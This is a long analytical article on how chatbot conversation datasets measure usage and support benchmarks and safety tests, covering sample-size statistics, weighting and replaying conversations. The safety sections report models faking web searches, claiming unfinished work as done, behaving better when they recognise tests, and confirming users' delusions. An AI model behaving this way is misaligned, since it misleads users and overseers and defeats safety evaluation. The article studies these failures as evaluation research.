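OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* describes an earlier version that used 100,000 messages a month, which was already enough to measure a topic with a 5% share to within about 0.14 percentage points. The tenfold increase makes estimates for small countries and rare topics more precise, but it doesn't correct for the accounts that OpenAI leaves out.

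The 2025 study that supplied the ChatGPT column similarly excluded business and education accounts, users who were not logged in, and deleted or banned accounts (The Decoder, *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*). Excluding banned accounts makes sense for a study of ordinary use, but it removes some of the people whose requests most worry safety researchers.

Country coverage also has gaps. OpenAI's map of use per person omits countries where the company does not operate. WildChat, which collected conversations through a free chat site, reached people whom OpenAI's figures leave out. Russia, China and Hong Kong supplied 30% of WildChat's first release.

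Fixed categories let researchers follow a topic over time, but they also limit what anyone can learn. Gupta and colleagues note that recent OpenAI and Anthropic reports do not mention erotic content, though it is common in WildChat. Such conversations could fall under categories on the list, such as fiction or role-play, but a reader can't tell how many do.

The definition of a topic can affect its measured share as much as the choice of people whose conversations are collected. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel in the United States, covering July 2025 to June 2026. When each conversation was assigned one main subject from a list of 28, health and medicine made up 10.2%. When a classifier checked every conversation for health and included emotional support, the share was 22%. OpenAI's figure, for a category that also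 includes fitness and beauty, was 5.7%. That figure covers the whole world and an earlier period, so part of the gap between it and the panel's results is real. But the difference between 10.2% and 22% arose within a single panel, and it is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and WildChat in the table above.

Other companies' figures are hard to use as a check because they describe different services at different levels of detail. According to *Where can AI be used?*, Anthropic used Claude to sort its conversations, while Microsoft and OpenAI used two different GPT models, so any differences between their results could come partly from the choice of model.

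Web traffic data is a more independent source, though it can't show what people asked. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD.AI analysis of SimilarWeb traffic data, found that over half of people aged 25 to 34 in the countries it covered used chatbots in February 2026, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over. In the Signals data, people aged 65 and over sent 2.7% of messages. These figures suggest that older people are scarce in donated histories partly because few of them use chatbots, not only because researchers fail to recruit them.

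### The AI Observatory

Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform from researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions. It combines seven datasets that earlier projects collected with users' consent, for a total of 24,521 conversations and 85,633 turns. About 5,000 people took part between 2023 and 2025, using 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

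The project's leaders object that companies choose which figures to release and that outsiders cannot confirm them. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, told Guo that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Shayne Longpre, who led the project with Reuel, added that no single company's report gives a complete picture. The reports also tend to omit differences between models, even those from the same company.

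These are good reasons not to rely on company reports alone, particularly when governments use them to judge the benefits and risks of AI. These reasons do not show that the published figures are wrong, and the Observatory can't easily show that either, because its 5,000 people are not a random sample of any company's users.

Pooling also combines the problems of all seven datasets, in proportion to their size. Suppose one dataset has 15,000 conversations, 20% of them about programming, and another has 5,000, 4% of them about programming. The pooled figure is 16% only because the first team happened to collect three times as many conversations. The 24,521 pooled conversations also cover 52 models, which is an average of about 470 per model before they are divided by country, language or topic.

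The Observatory is more useful for comparing models within one dataset, where the same recruitment and rules apply to every model. If people use one model for advice and another for code in several of the seven datasets, the pattern is unlikely to result from how one team recruited participants.

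## What a larger sample can and cannot correct

Pooling datasets, as the AI Observatory does, produces more conversations, but their number is a poor guide to an estimate's accuracy because people repeat themselves and choose whether to take part. Statisticians express the resulting loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate.

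### Many conversations from one person

Someone who asked a chatbot about programming yesterday is likely to do so again, so their hundredth conversation adds less information than a new user's first. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that Bing Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as changes within one person's history.

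Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of conversations are about health, and codes each conversation as 1 or 0. Let σ² be the variance of that code and r the correlation between two conversations from the same person. If r is 0, one person's conversations are no more alike than those of strangers. If r is 1, they are all the same. The average of m conversations from one person has the variance

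[mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The term mσ² comes from the conversations themselves, and the other term comes from the pairs they form. Averaging over k people divides this variance by k. With n = km conversations in total, the result is (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]. A simple random sample of n_eff conversations would have a variance of σ²/n_eff, and setting the two equal gives

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r].

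The true r depends on the topic, so the values here are assumptions. URS has 1,846 cases, about 2.6 per person, and at r = 0.1 they are equivalent to about 1,590 independent cases. InVivoGPT has 138,231 conversations, about 461 per person, and at the same r they are equivalent to about 2,940 independent ones. InVivoGPT has 75 times as many conversations as URS but less than twice the effective sample size.

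As m grows, n_eff approaches the number of people divided by r. At r = 0.1, the effective sample size from InVivoGPT's 300 donors therefore can't exceed 3,000 independent conversations, however long their histories are.

### Why unequal contributions make it worse

The formula assumes that everyone contributes the same number of conversations. The loss comes from pairs of conversations by the same person, and someone with twice as many conversations supplies about four times as many pairs. When contributions differ, m has to give way to a larger number,

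m* = Σmᵢ² / Σmᵢ = mean + variance/mean,

where mᵢ is the number of conversations from person i. Karnam and colleagues report a mean of 460.8 conversations per donor and a standard deviation of 531.1, so m* is about 1,073.

| Assumed r | URS, equal contributions | InVivoGPT, equal contributions | InVivoGPT, actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,790 | 13,560 | 6,160 |
| 0.1 | 1,590 | 2,940 | 1,280 |
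| 0.3 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 430 |

The number of cases each person contributed to URS is unknown, but the form asked for at most ten. At r = 0.1, the effective size of URS is therefore at least about 970, not far below InVivoGPT's.

WildChat is a more extreme case. Its 4.7 million conversations average 1.8 per user, with a standard deviation of 247.9, so at r = 0.1 the effective sample size is only about 1,390. Even this may be too high, because many of the heaviest users are probably programs, which repeat themselves far more than people do. Hicke and Tomlinson's filter allowed no address more than 161 conversations and left 2.5 million of those in the public release. With that cap, m* cannot exceed 161, so the effective sample size is at least 148,000 at the same r. The two figures come from different versions of WildChat, but they suggest that deleting a fifth of the conversations can raise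 the effective sample size about a hundredfold.

Researchers can also average within each person before averaging across people. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from ten people's long-running conversations, reports its results both ways because two of the ten supplied 73% of the turns. In InVivoGPT, where every donor has at least 100 conversations, weighting donors equally would give an effective sample size between 2,750 and 3,000 at r = 0.1. Labelling 30 random conversations from each donor, 9,000 in all, would still give about 2,310. But an average that weights donors equally describes the typical donor's mix of topics, while a pooled average describes the mix across all conversations, so the choice depends on which mix the researcher wants to measure.

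### How large the loss is in real logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how a model's refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message. Grouping WildChat conversations by user multiplied the standard errors by about 1.2 to 6.55, depending on the model and the sample. The largest increase was for 29,936 GPT-3.5 conversations that began with risky prompts. Effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, so it fell 43-fold, and those conversations gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

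Those conversations came from 10,130 addresses, or about three per address. If every address had contributed three, the effective size would have fallen by at most a factor of three, even at r = 1. Most of the loss in effective size must therefore come from a few addresses with many conversations. Grouping the conversations by address also changed the finding. Before the grouping, a refusal seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 10.3. Afterwards, the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2, which is compatible with no effect.

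LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so Kireyev could not group its conversations by user and grouped nearly identical prompts instead. On the GPT-3.5 conversations from WildChat, where both methods were possible, grouping by prompt gave an interval only a little over half as wide as grouping by user did. The intervals for LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore be too narrow.

Counting turns instead of conversations exaggerates the evidence further. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) tested for links between text measurements and manipulation labels in 11,639 turn pairs from 202 conversations. Of the 65 links that seemed significant when turns were treated as independent, 30 were no longer significant under a method that accounted for the dependence between turns. The conversations came from only four people, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the turn pairs, so collecting more turns from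 them would reveal little about other users.

### Self-selection and Meng's identity

The clustering formula assumes that the people are a random sample, but none of these collections is based on one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the resulting error.

Let R be 1 for everyone in the population who takes part and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the fraction who take part. Let G be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for people who have asked a chatbot about their health and 0 for those who have not. The average of G among participants equals the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true average of G gives

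error = [mean(RG) − mean(R) × mean(G)] / f.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of G and dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

This is algebra and needs no assumption about how people came to take part, though it does require that G is recorded correctly. A simple random sample of n_eff people has an expected squared error of about σ²/n_eff. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

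n_eff = f / [(1 − f)ρ²].

Suppose there are 700 million chatbot users and ρ is 0.005. WildChat's 2.64 million users would be 0.38% of the total, and the estimate would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 150 people. For something that half of all users do, the error would be about 4 percentage points. A researcher who mistook WildChat for a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for this problem, in which more data makes researchers surer of a wrong estimate.

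Karnam and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 10% of the world's population used ChatGPT by July 2025, which is of the same order as the population assumed here. If there were a billion users instead, the effective sample size would fall to about 106, because the same 2.64 million people would be a smaller fraction of the total.

### How far to trust the assumed correlation

The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's analysis of a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Trump supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference. Meng calculated that, at this correlation, answers from 2.3 million voters would be about as informative as 400 answers from a random sample. Nobody can estimate ρ from the collected data alone, because the data include only people who took part. Meng could estimate it only because the election had revealed the true result.

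There is no such result for chatbot use, but the gap that Hicke and Tomlinson found between WildChat and Copilot suggests how large the error could be. Among the least active users, programming's share was 14.5% in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. If the Copilot figure were true of all chatbot users, WildChat's estimate would be no more accurate than one from about five randomly chosen people, since n_eff is also σ² divided by the squared error. For creative writing, at 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, it would be no more accurate than an estimate from one person. Copilot has its own peculiarities, so these numbers are not estimates of WildChat's actual accuracy, but they suggest that 0.005, which implies an error of less than 2 percentage points for programming, is not a pessimistic assumption.

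A correlation found in one collection can't be assumed to hold in a collection of a very different size. With 300 donors out of 700 million users, ρ can't exceed 0.00065 for something that half of users do, even if every donor does it. Error in percentage points is easier to compare across collections. For a share near 50%, a collection of any size with an error of 4 points is no more accurate than a random sample of about 156 people, and one with an error of 1 point is no more accurate than a random sample of about 2,500.

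Doubling WildChat's size would double its effective size to about 300 if ρ stayed at 0.005. But if the new users resembled the existing ones, adding 2.64 million of them would leave the error at 4 points. Similarly, ten times as many Prolific respondents would give URS a more precise estimate of what Prolific users report.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a critique of large COVID-19 surveys, objects that Meng's measure covers only sampling bias and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The objection is fair, because a collection that overstates programming's share by 9 points in both January and June still gives the correct change between the two months. But this requires the bias to stay constant, which is doubtful for WildChat, where automated traffic came in bursts.

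### Weighting an invented sample

Weighting gives more influence to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. In an invented example, 1,000 volunteers come from two countries, A and B, and the researcher knows the share of all chatbot users in each country and age group. Each person's weight is their group's share of all users divided by its share of the sample.

| Group | People in sample | Share of all users | Weight | Have asked about health, in sample | True share if such people are half as likely to join |
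|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 35 | 500 | 20% | 0.4 | 20% | 33% |
| A, 35 and over | 200 | 20% | 1.0 | 40% | 57% |
| B, under 35 | 200 | 30% | 1.5 | 30% | 46% |
| B, 35 and over | 100 | 30% | 3.0 | 50% | 67% |

In the sample, 29% have asked about health, and weighting raises the estimate to 36%. If the volunteers in each group resemble the group's other users, 36% differs from the true share only by chance, and weighting has removed an error of 7 points.

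The last column shows what happens if people who ask about health are half as likely to volunteer, whatever their age and country. The true figure is then 52%. Weighting raises the estimate from 29% to 36%, which is still 16 points too low, because the weights adjust for age and country but not for this reluctance to volunteer.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. If each answer has variance σ², a weighted average has the variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives a formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

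n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 1,630, so the 1,000 people count as about 613. The margin of error rises from 2.8 points to 3.8.

Kish's formula measures only this loss of precision, not any remaining bias. The weighted version of Meng's identity covers both. In this example, the weights multiply the size factor by about 1.28, so they reduce the error only if they cut the correlation by more than about 22%.

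Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested weighting where they knew the right answer. They treated 1.48 million Californian census-survey records as a population and tried to estimate how many people had public health coverage. They drew samples of about 74,000 "volunteers", whose chance of joining depended partly on income, and set the bias to match the range of errors in real opt-in surveys. Depending on the bias, the 74,000 volunteers were as useful as a random sample of about 255, 64 or 7 people.

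They then combined the volunteers with a random sample of about 7,300 people and calculated weights from age, race and sex, but not income. In the worst case, the typical error for a local area was still about 17 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 3% of the time. When the weights also used health coverage itself, which the random sample recorded, the typical error fell to about 5 points and the intervals contained the true value 79% of the time.

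### Whether the necessary totals exist

To weight a sample of chatbot users, a researcher needs to know how many users are in each group. Census counts can't supply these numbers because they include people who never use a chatbot. OpenAI's estimate of users, 10% of the world's population, has no breakdown by age or country. The company's Signals data give ages only as shares of messages, so they could help weight a collection of messages from adults' personal ChatGPT accounts, but not a sample of people who use several services.

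Totals can also go out of date quickly. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute such shifts mainly to new users with different habits.

Reliable totals can be used for weighting only if the collection recorded the same characteristics and includes people from every group. WildChat records countries but not ages. InVivoGPT records both, but only four of its donors are 65 or older, so a large weight for that group would multiply the habits of four people. It has no donors in India, so weighting cannot make it represent users there.

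The best available totals would probably come from random surveys of the general population that ask who uses chatbots, which services they use and how often. These surveys can provide trustworthy figures for a single country, though refusals can bias them too. No comparable totals seem to exist for chatbot users worldwide.

### Which remedy suits which error

| Problem | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
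| A few people supply most of the conversations | More people, with a limit on conversations from each | Bias in who takes part |
| Too little material to follow changes or rare uses within a person | More conversations from each person | The small number of people |
| Known groups are likely to be scarce, and recruitment has not finished | Quotas | Differences between participants and others in the same group |
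| Known groups are scarce in finished data | Weights, if reliable totals exist | The same differences, and less precision |
| Participants differ in ways that nobody recorded | A second source that measures the same outcome in a random sample | Errors in the second source |

Quotas are better than weights when researchers can still choose whom to recruit. In the invented example, recruiting 200, 200, 300 and 300 people from the four groups would make the same correction as weighting, but would keep the effective sample size at 1,000 instead of reducing it to 613.

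A second source can be much smaller than the main collection. If selection has reduced WildChat to the equivalent of a random sample of 150 people, a random sample of 500 would estimate a single proportion more accurately. WildChat would still be more useful for finding unusual requests and seeing how people phrase them. Researchers should collect a few recent conversations from each person in the random sample, because people's general descriptions of their own use are unreliable.

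## Effects on benchmarks and safety tests

Evaluators usually have to test models on whatever conversations have already been collected. Gaps in that collection can affect which model ranks highest and how often each one seems to fail.

### How URS became a benchmark

Wang and colleagues turned URS into a benchmark by putting users' questions from 1,024 of its 1,846 cases to ten models and having GPT-4 grade the answers. GPT-4 first wrote an answer to each question. The researchers checked these answers by hand and used them as references worth 8 points out of 10. GPT-4 then graded each model's answer using the question, the user's intent and the reference.

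The judge compared the new answer with the reference answer, scored the new one on five criteria and combined these scores into a final score from 1 to 10. The criteria depended on the user's intent. For factual questions, they were factuality, user satisfaction, clarity, completeness and logical coherence. For leisure, engagement, appropriateness and creativity replaced the last three. An irrelevant, harmful or fundamentally wrong answer could get at most 2 points, while one about as good as the reference got 7 or 8.

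GPT-4o came first with an average of 8.15, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7.50 and Qwen-max with 7.48. Deepseek-chat came last with 6.29. The companies have since replaced these models, so the scores are useful mainly as an example of the results such a benchmark produces.

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and graded the results, which may have favoured the winner, also a GPT-4 model. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison between GPT-4o and Claude on 200 cases with other judges and references. GPT-4o stayed ahead whenever GPT-4 had written the references, and also when Qwen supplied both the references and the grades. With Claude's references, the two were about level. They conclude that any bias does not affect the ranking. However, they found that Qwen and GLM-4 strongly favoured their own answers when they wrote the references and did the grading, so the size of GPT-4o's lead is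 doubtful.

On 57 factual questions, GPT-4 scored 8.63 when it answered from memory and 6.47 when it summarised the top five Google results. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of how well language models answer factual questions. The reference answers may also explain the gap, because GPT-4 wrote them, and a correct answer based on web pages could lose points for differing from them.

### Whether the scores match people's opinions

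Wang and colleagues checked the benchmark against 420 people's ratings of their general satisfaction with chatbots for each intent. The correlation between average satisfaction and average benchmark score was 0.95, but it is based on only six data points, one per intent.

Fisher's transformation, z = artanh(r), is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a correlation. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 1.83 and the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.70 to 2.96, which converts back to correlations from about 0.60 to 0.99, so the agreement could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

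Much of the correlation may also come from a single contrast, since user ratings and benchmark scores were both lower for advice, creativity and leisure than for the other three intents. That alone can produce a high correlation, even if the two measures disagree about everything else. The scores are also averages across all ten models, so the check can't show whether the benchmark ranks the models correctly.

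A separate test addressed the ranking. Five annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They could not judge 50 of the pairs because they lacked the necessary knowledge. Wang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the rest, which gives each model a strength β so that the chance of model i beating model j is

exp(βᵢ) / [exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)].

The strengths had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark scores. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.99, so this is better evidence than the comparison across intents. But the 350 usable comparisons average fewer than eight for each of the 45 possible pairs of models. That is enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not enough to distinguish Claude from Qwen-max.

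Neither check corrects for scoring only one reply. A model that responds to "Funny birthday message" by asking who the message is for could get just 3 or 4 points, the score for a harmless answer that does not meet the user's needs.

### How the mix of cases can decide a ranking

Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen-max by 0.02 points overall, but each did better on three of the six intents.

| Intent | Cases | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen-max | Leader |
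|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving professional problems | 404 | 7.62 | 7.53 | Claude by 0.09 |
| Factual question answering | 259 | 7.73 | 7.64 | Claude by 0.09 |
| Asking for advice | 116 | 7.01 | 7.28 | Qwen by 0.27 |
| Seeking creativity | 86 | 7.08 | 7.10 | Qwen by 0.02 |
| Leisure | 83 | 7.16 | 6.63 | Claude by 0.53 |
| Text assistant | 82 | 7.66 | 8.24 | Qwen by 0.58 |
| Average on the published mix | 1,024 | 7.50 | 7.48 | Claude by 0.02 |
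| Average with equal weights | | 7.38 | 7.40 | Qwen by 0.02 |

The six counts add up to 1,030 rather than 1,024, a difference too small to matter here. Professional problems and factual questions make up almost two-thirds of the cases, and Claude had a slight lead on both. If every intent is weighted equally, Qwen-max moves ahead of Claude, even though the answers are the same.

Equal weights are no more correct than the published ones, because people don't use chatbots equally for all six purposes. Help with text makes up 8% of the scored cases. If that share rose above about 11% and the other intents kept their proportions, Qwen-max would overtake Claude. In OpenAI's Signals data, writing still made up about 21% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026, despite a decline since 2024. OpenAI's category is not identical to help with text, but the gap between 8% and 21% is large. If respondents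 avoided pasting in their emails and reports, as seems likely, that alone could have put Claude ahead.

The language mix of the scored cases seems to have changed the result even more than the weighting of intents. Qwen-max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher than Claude on the English cases and lower on the Chinese ones. English makes up 55% of URS but only about a fifth of the cases that the researchers scored. Weighting the published scores by the full dataset's mix of languages and intents gives Qwen-max 7.72 and Claude 7.55. This estimate is rough because the English scores for advice, creativity and leisure rest on only about 43 cases in total.

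The difference of 0.02 would mean little even if the mix were right. If the gap between the two models' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error with 1,024 questions would be about 0.09 points, more than four times the difference. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows how easily close rankings change. Rewording the prompts moved some of its 15 models by up to seven places, although the best and worst groups stayed clearly apart. Evaluators could avoid having to choose a mix by reporting the scores for each intent and letting readers apply their own weights.

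Weights can also come from people's preferences. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of individual benchmark questions until the resulting ranking matched people's choices between models. In experiments with 4,576 models and six benchmarks, the new rankings usually also matched preferences between models that had not been used to set the weights. However, weights learned from an unusual group of users will reproduce that group's preferences.

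### Replaying conversations with a new model

Safety testers often need to know how frequently a model will misbehave, as well as which model is better. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to estimate this from past conversations:

1. Researchers take a random sample of user messages from conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
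2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for 20 known problems, such as sexual content, hate or lying about the results of a tool. The share of replies with a problem is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the researchers apply the same checks to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

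The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so even this production data has gaps.

OpenAI's older test used prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Such prompts show how a model responds to difficult requests, but not how often people send similar ones. For GPT-5.4, the older test gave an estimate of 0.7 replies per 100,000 that would help with non-violent wrongdoing. The replayed conversations gave an estimate of 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. When the rate of a problem changed by at least half between models, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the older test.

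A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was about as accurate as replaying, which was closer for only 11 of the 20 problems. Replaying was closer for 8 of the 11 problems whose rates changed substantially, but nobody knows before a release which problems those will be. Williams and colleagues also corrected an error in one of the comparisons after seeing the real results, and they say that this comparison should not count as confirming their prediction.

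The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service. Without these differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. So when the test used recent conversations from the same service, the choice of conversations was not the main source of error.

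Real conversations are also useful because models rarely take them for tests. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with an ordinary user. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, but nearly all material from traditional tests.

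### WildChat in place of production data

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those on ChatGPT.

Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.0025). The rates estimated from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those estimated from recent ChatGPT conversations.

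Conversations from 2023 and 2024 were surprisingly informative about models from 2025 and 2026. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates. Individual forecasts can still be far off. The real rate was within a factor of about 11 for 95% of them, so a forecast of 10 in 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000.

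The largest errors were for problems involving tools and longer tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. Errors for six such problems were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little that could provoke these problems. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

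Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, which is difficult to do with private data. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Everyday chats could reveal how a model will behave when much is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults such as making things up. The second explanation is easier to believe because WildChat contains little that resembles Petri's scenarios.

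Testers who want newer public conversations have no easy choice. Replaying the later WildChat release would probably produce too few sexual or hateful replies, because the public version leaves out toxic conversations. The test would also include the automated traffic unless the tester stops at September 2024, as Hicke and Tomlinson did. LMSYS-Chat-1M is even older, and Kireyev notes that it does not record the settings that control how random a model's replies are.

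Even perfect data would not reveal very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With 100,000 independent conversations, a problem has to occur about three times in 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Repeated requests from the same people would reduce the effective sample size and make rare problems easier to miss.

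### Health advice in donated histories

Researchers can also use donated histories for safety tests, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did in their study of ChatGPT's health advice in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found the health conversations by grouping all the conversations by topic, then having GPT-4o-mini sort the messages in health-related groups by intent. The model's labels matched a researcher's on 82 of 100 test messages. The health conversations came from 754 people.

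Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how likely each reply was to cause harm, how serious the harm would be and whether the reply contained adequate warnings. It then gave the reply an overall safety score from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as high-risk. The median score was 6, but the share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan.

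Questions about managing a condition or taking a medicine were high-risk in 40% to 48% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for requests for general health information. This probably explains part of Nigeria's low overall rate, since general information made up 48.9% of its health conversations and no more than about 31% elsewhere. A health benchmark could likewise halve its failure rate by including more general questions.

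One of the researchers read 400 of the conversations and found a concrete fault in each of the 128 that Gemini had rated high-risk. In one, ChatGPT listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion. In another, it advised against testing a baby for tuberculosis after exposure to the disease. This is good evidence that the ratings identify real problems, though independent ratings by doctors who had not seen Gemini's scores would be stronger evidence.

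The second round of ratings took the user's history into account and covered only the 5,657 conversations, from 427 people, for which earlier chats had revealed something relevant. These conversations were already riskier than average in the first round, with 29.3% rated high-risk, and that share rose to 44.9% in the second. For example, the score for advice to do heavy exercises fell from 6 to 1 because the user had once had surgery on the small intestine. The ratings for likelihood, severity and warnings all moved in the riskier direction, although their definitions had not changed. This makes it less likely that the new instructions alone caused the rise.

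In the first round, the high-risk share was higher for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-3.5 in all four countries. In India, it rose from 10.9% to 28.9%. Among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about their health, the share was 19.0% for GPT-5 and 27.8% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 had lower rates than GPT-5.1, but on far fewer conversations.

Part of the rise may come from scoring each conversation by its worst reply. If every reply had a 3% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, 14% of conversations with five replies and 46% of those with twenty would be high-risk. Models with longer conversations would therefore look more dangerous even if each reply were equally safe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella mention longer conversations as a possible cause and claim only that the risk did not fall. Replaying the same health questions with each model, as OpenAI does, would help separate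 the effect of the model from that of the questions people asked.

### Unethical replies in shared conversations

Real logs can also supply test cases that people would not think to write. In *An Ethical Dataset from Real-World Interactions Between Users and Large Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025) searched ShareGPT for replies with ethical problems. After they removed conversations in other languages, 731,753 messages remained. GPT-3.5 marked 4,060 of them as problematic, and GPT-4 confirmed 2,452. Using the cheaper GPT-3.5 for the first pass reduced the cost from about $7,200 to $70.

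Each case in the resulting Eagle dataset contains the problematic reply, the conversation leading up to it, and one or more of four labels: social bias (1,004 cases), opinion bias (831), toxic language (1,078) and immorality (1,548). Four doctoral students checked 100 cases per label and agreed with 81% to 88% of them.

To use Eagle as a test, Kaneko and colleagues calculate the probability a model assigns to ChatGPT's original reply, given the conversation before it. They tried this on small models they had trained on varying amounts of unethical text. For social bias, the rank correlation between the Eagle score and the amount of unethical text was 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the usual score on BBQ, a benchmark people wrote using templates. Combining the two raised the correlation to as much as 0.70, which supports the researchers' view that real and written cases complement each other.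 For toxic language, however, Eagle alone did no better than the existing benchmark.

One weakness of this method is that a model may assign a low probability to an old ChatGPT reply and still write an equally offensive reply of its own. Having the model write a new reply would test for this directly.

The 2,452 cases are 0.34% of the messages, but this figure does not measure how often ChatGPT produces unethical replies. People chose which conversations to share on ShareGPT, and Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that these may not reflect all real use. The software may also have missed many cases. If only 1% of the messages it left out were problematic, it missed about 7,300, three times as many as it found. These limitations matter little for the dataset's purpose, which is to collect kinds of failure that other tests lack.

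### Reports from people affected by delusions

Some harms are too rare or develop too slowly for any of these tests to find easily. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Of 237 responses, 185 were detailed enough to use. The people affected wrote 95 of those 185, and relatives, partners or others wrote 90.

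Two raters with clinical experience read each report. They found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, most often the belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of these 102, the chatbot had confirmed the person's beliefs. More than half of all the reports described social isolation, a third described the breakdown of a relationship, and four mentioned a death by suicide. The raters often found the accounts hard to classify and agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present (Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

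These reports include details that a chat log does not, such as a lost job or a partner's account of how someone changed. Reports from relatives and partners were especially important because people in a delusional state often do not recognise it. Loss of insight appeared 38 percentage points more often in their reports than in first-hand ones. Among the reports that stated how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months, so a test that ends after one reply could easily miss the problem.

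The reports cannot show how common the harm is. The 102 delusional cases make up 55% of the reports, but people came to the website because they believed a chatbot had caused harm. Nobody knows how many others had similar experiences and never heard of the form. Dividing the 126 reports that involved ChatGPT by its 900 million weekly users would give about one in seven million, but that rate reflects the reach of a small support group more than the risk. Morrin and colleagues likewise describe their results as an early warning rather than evidence of how often such harm occurs or whether chatbots cause it.

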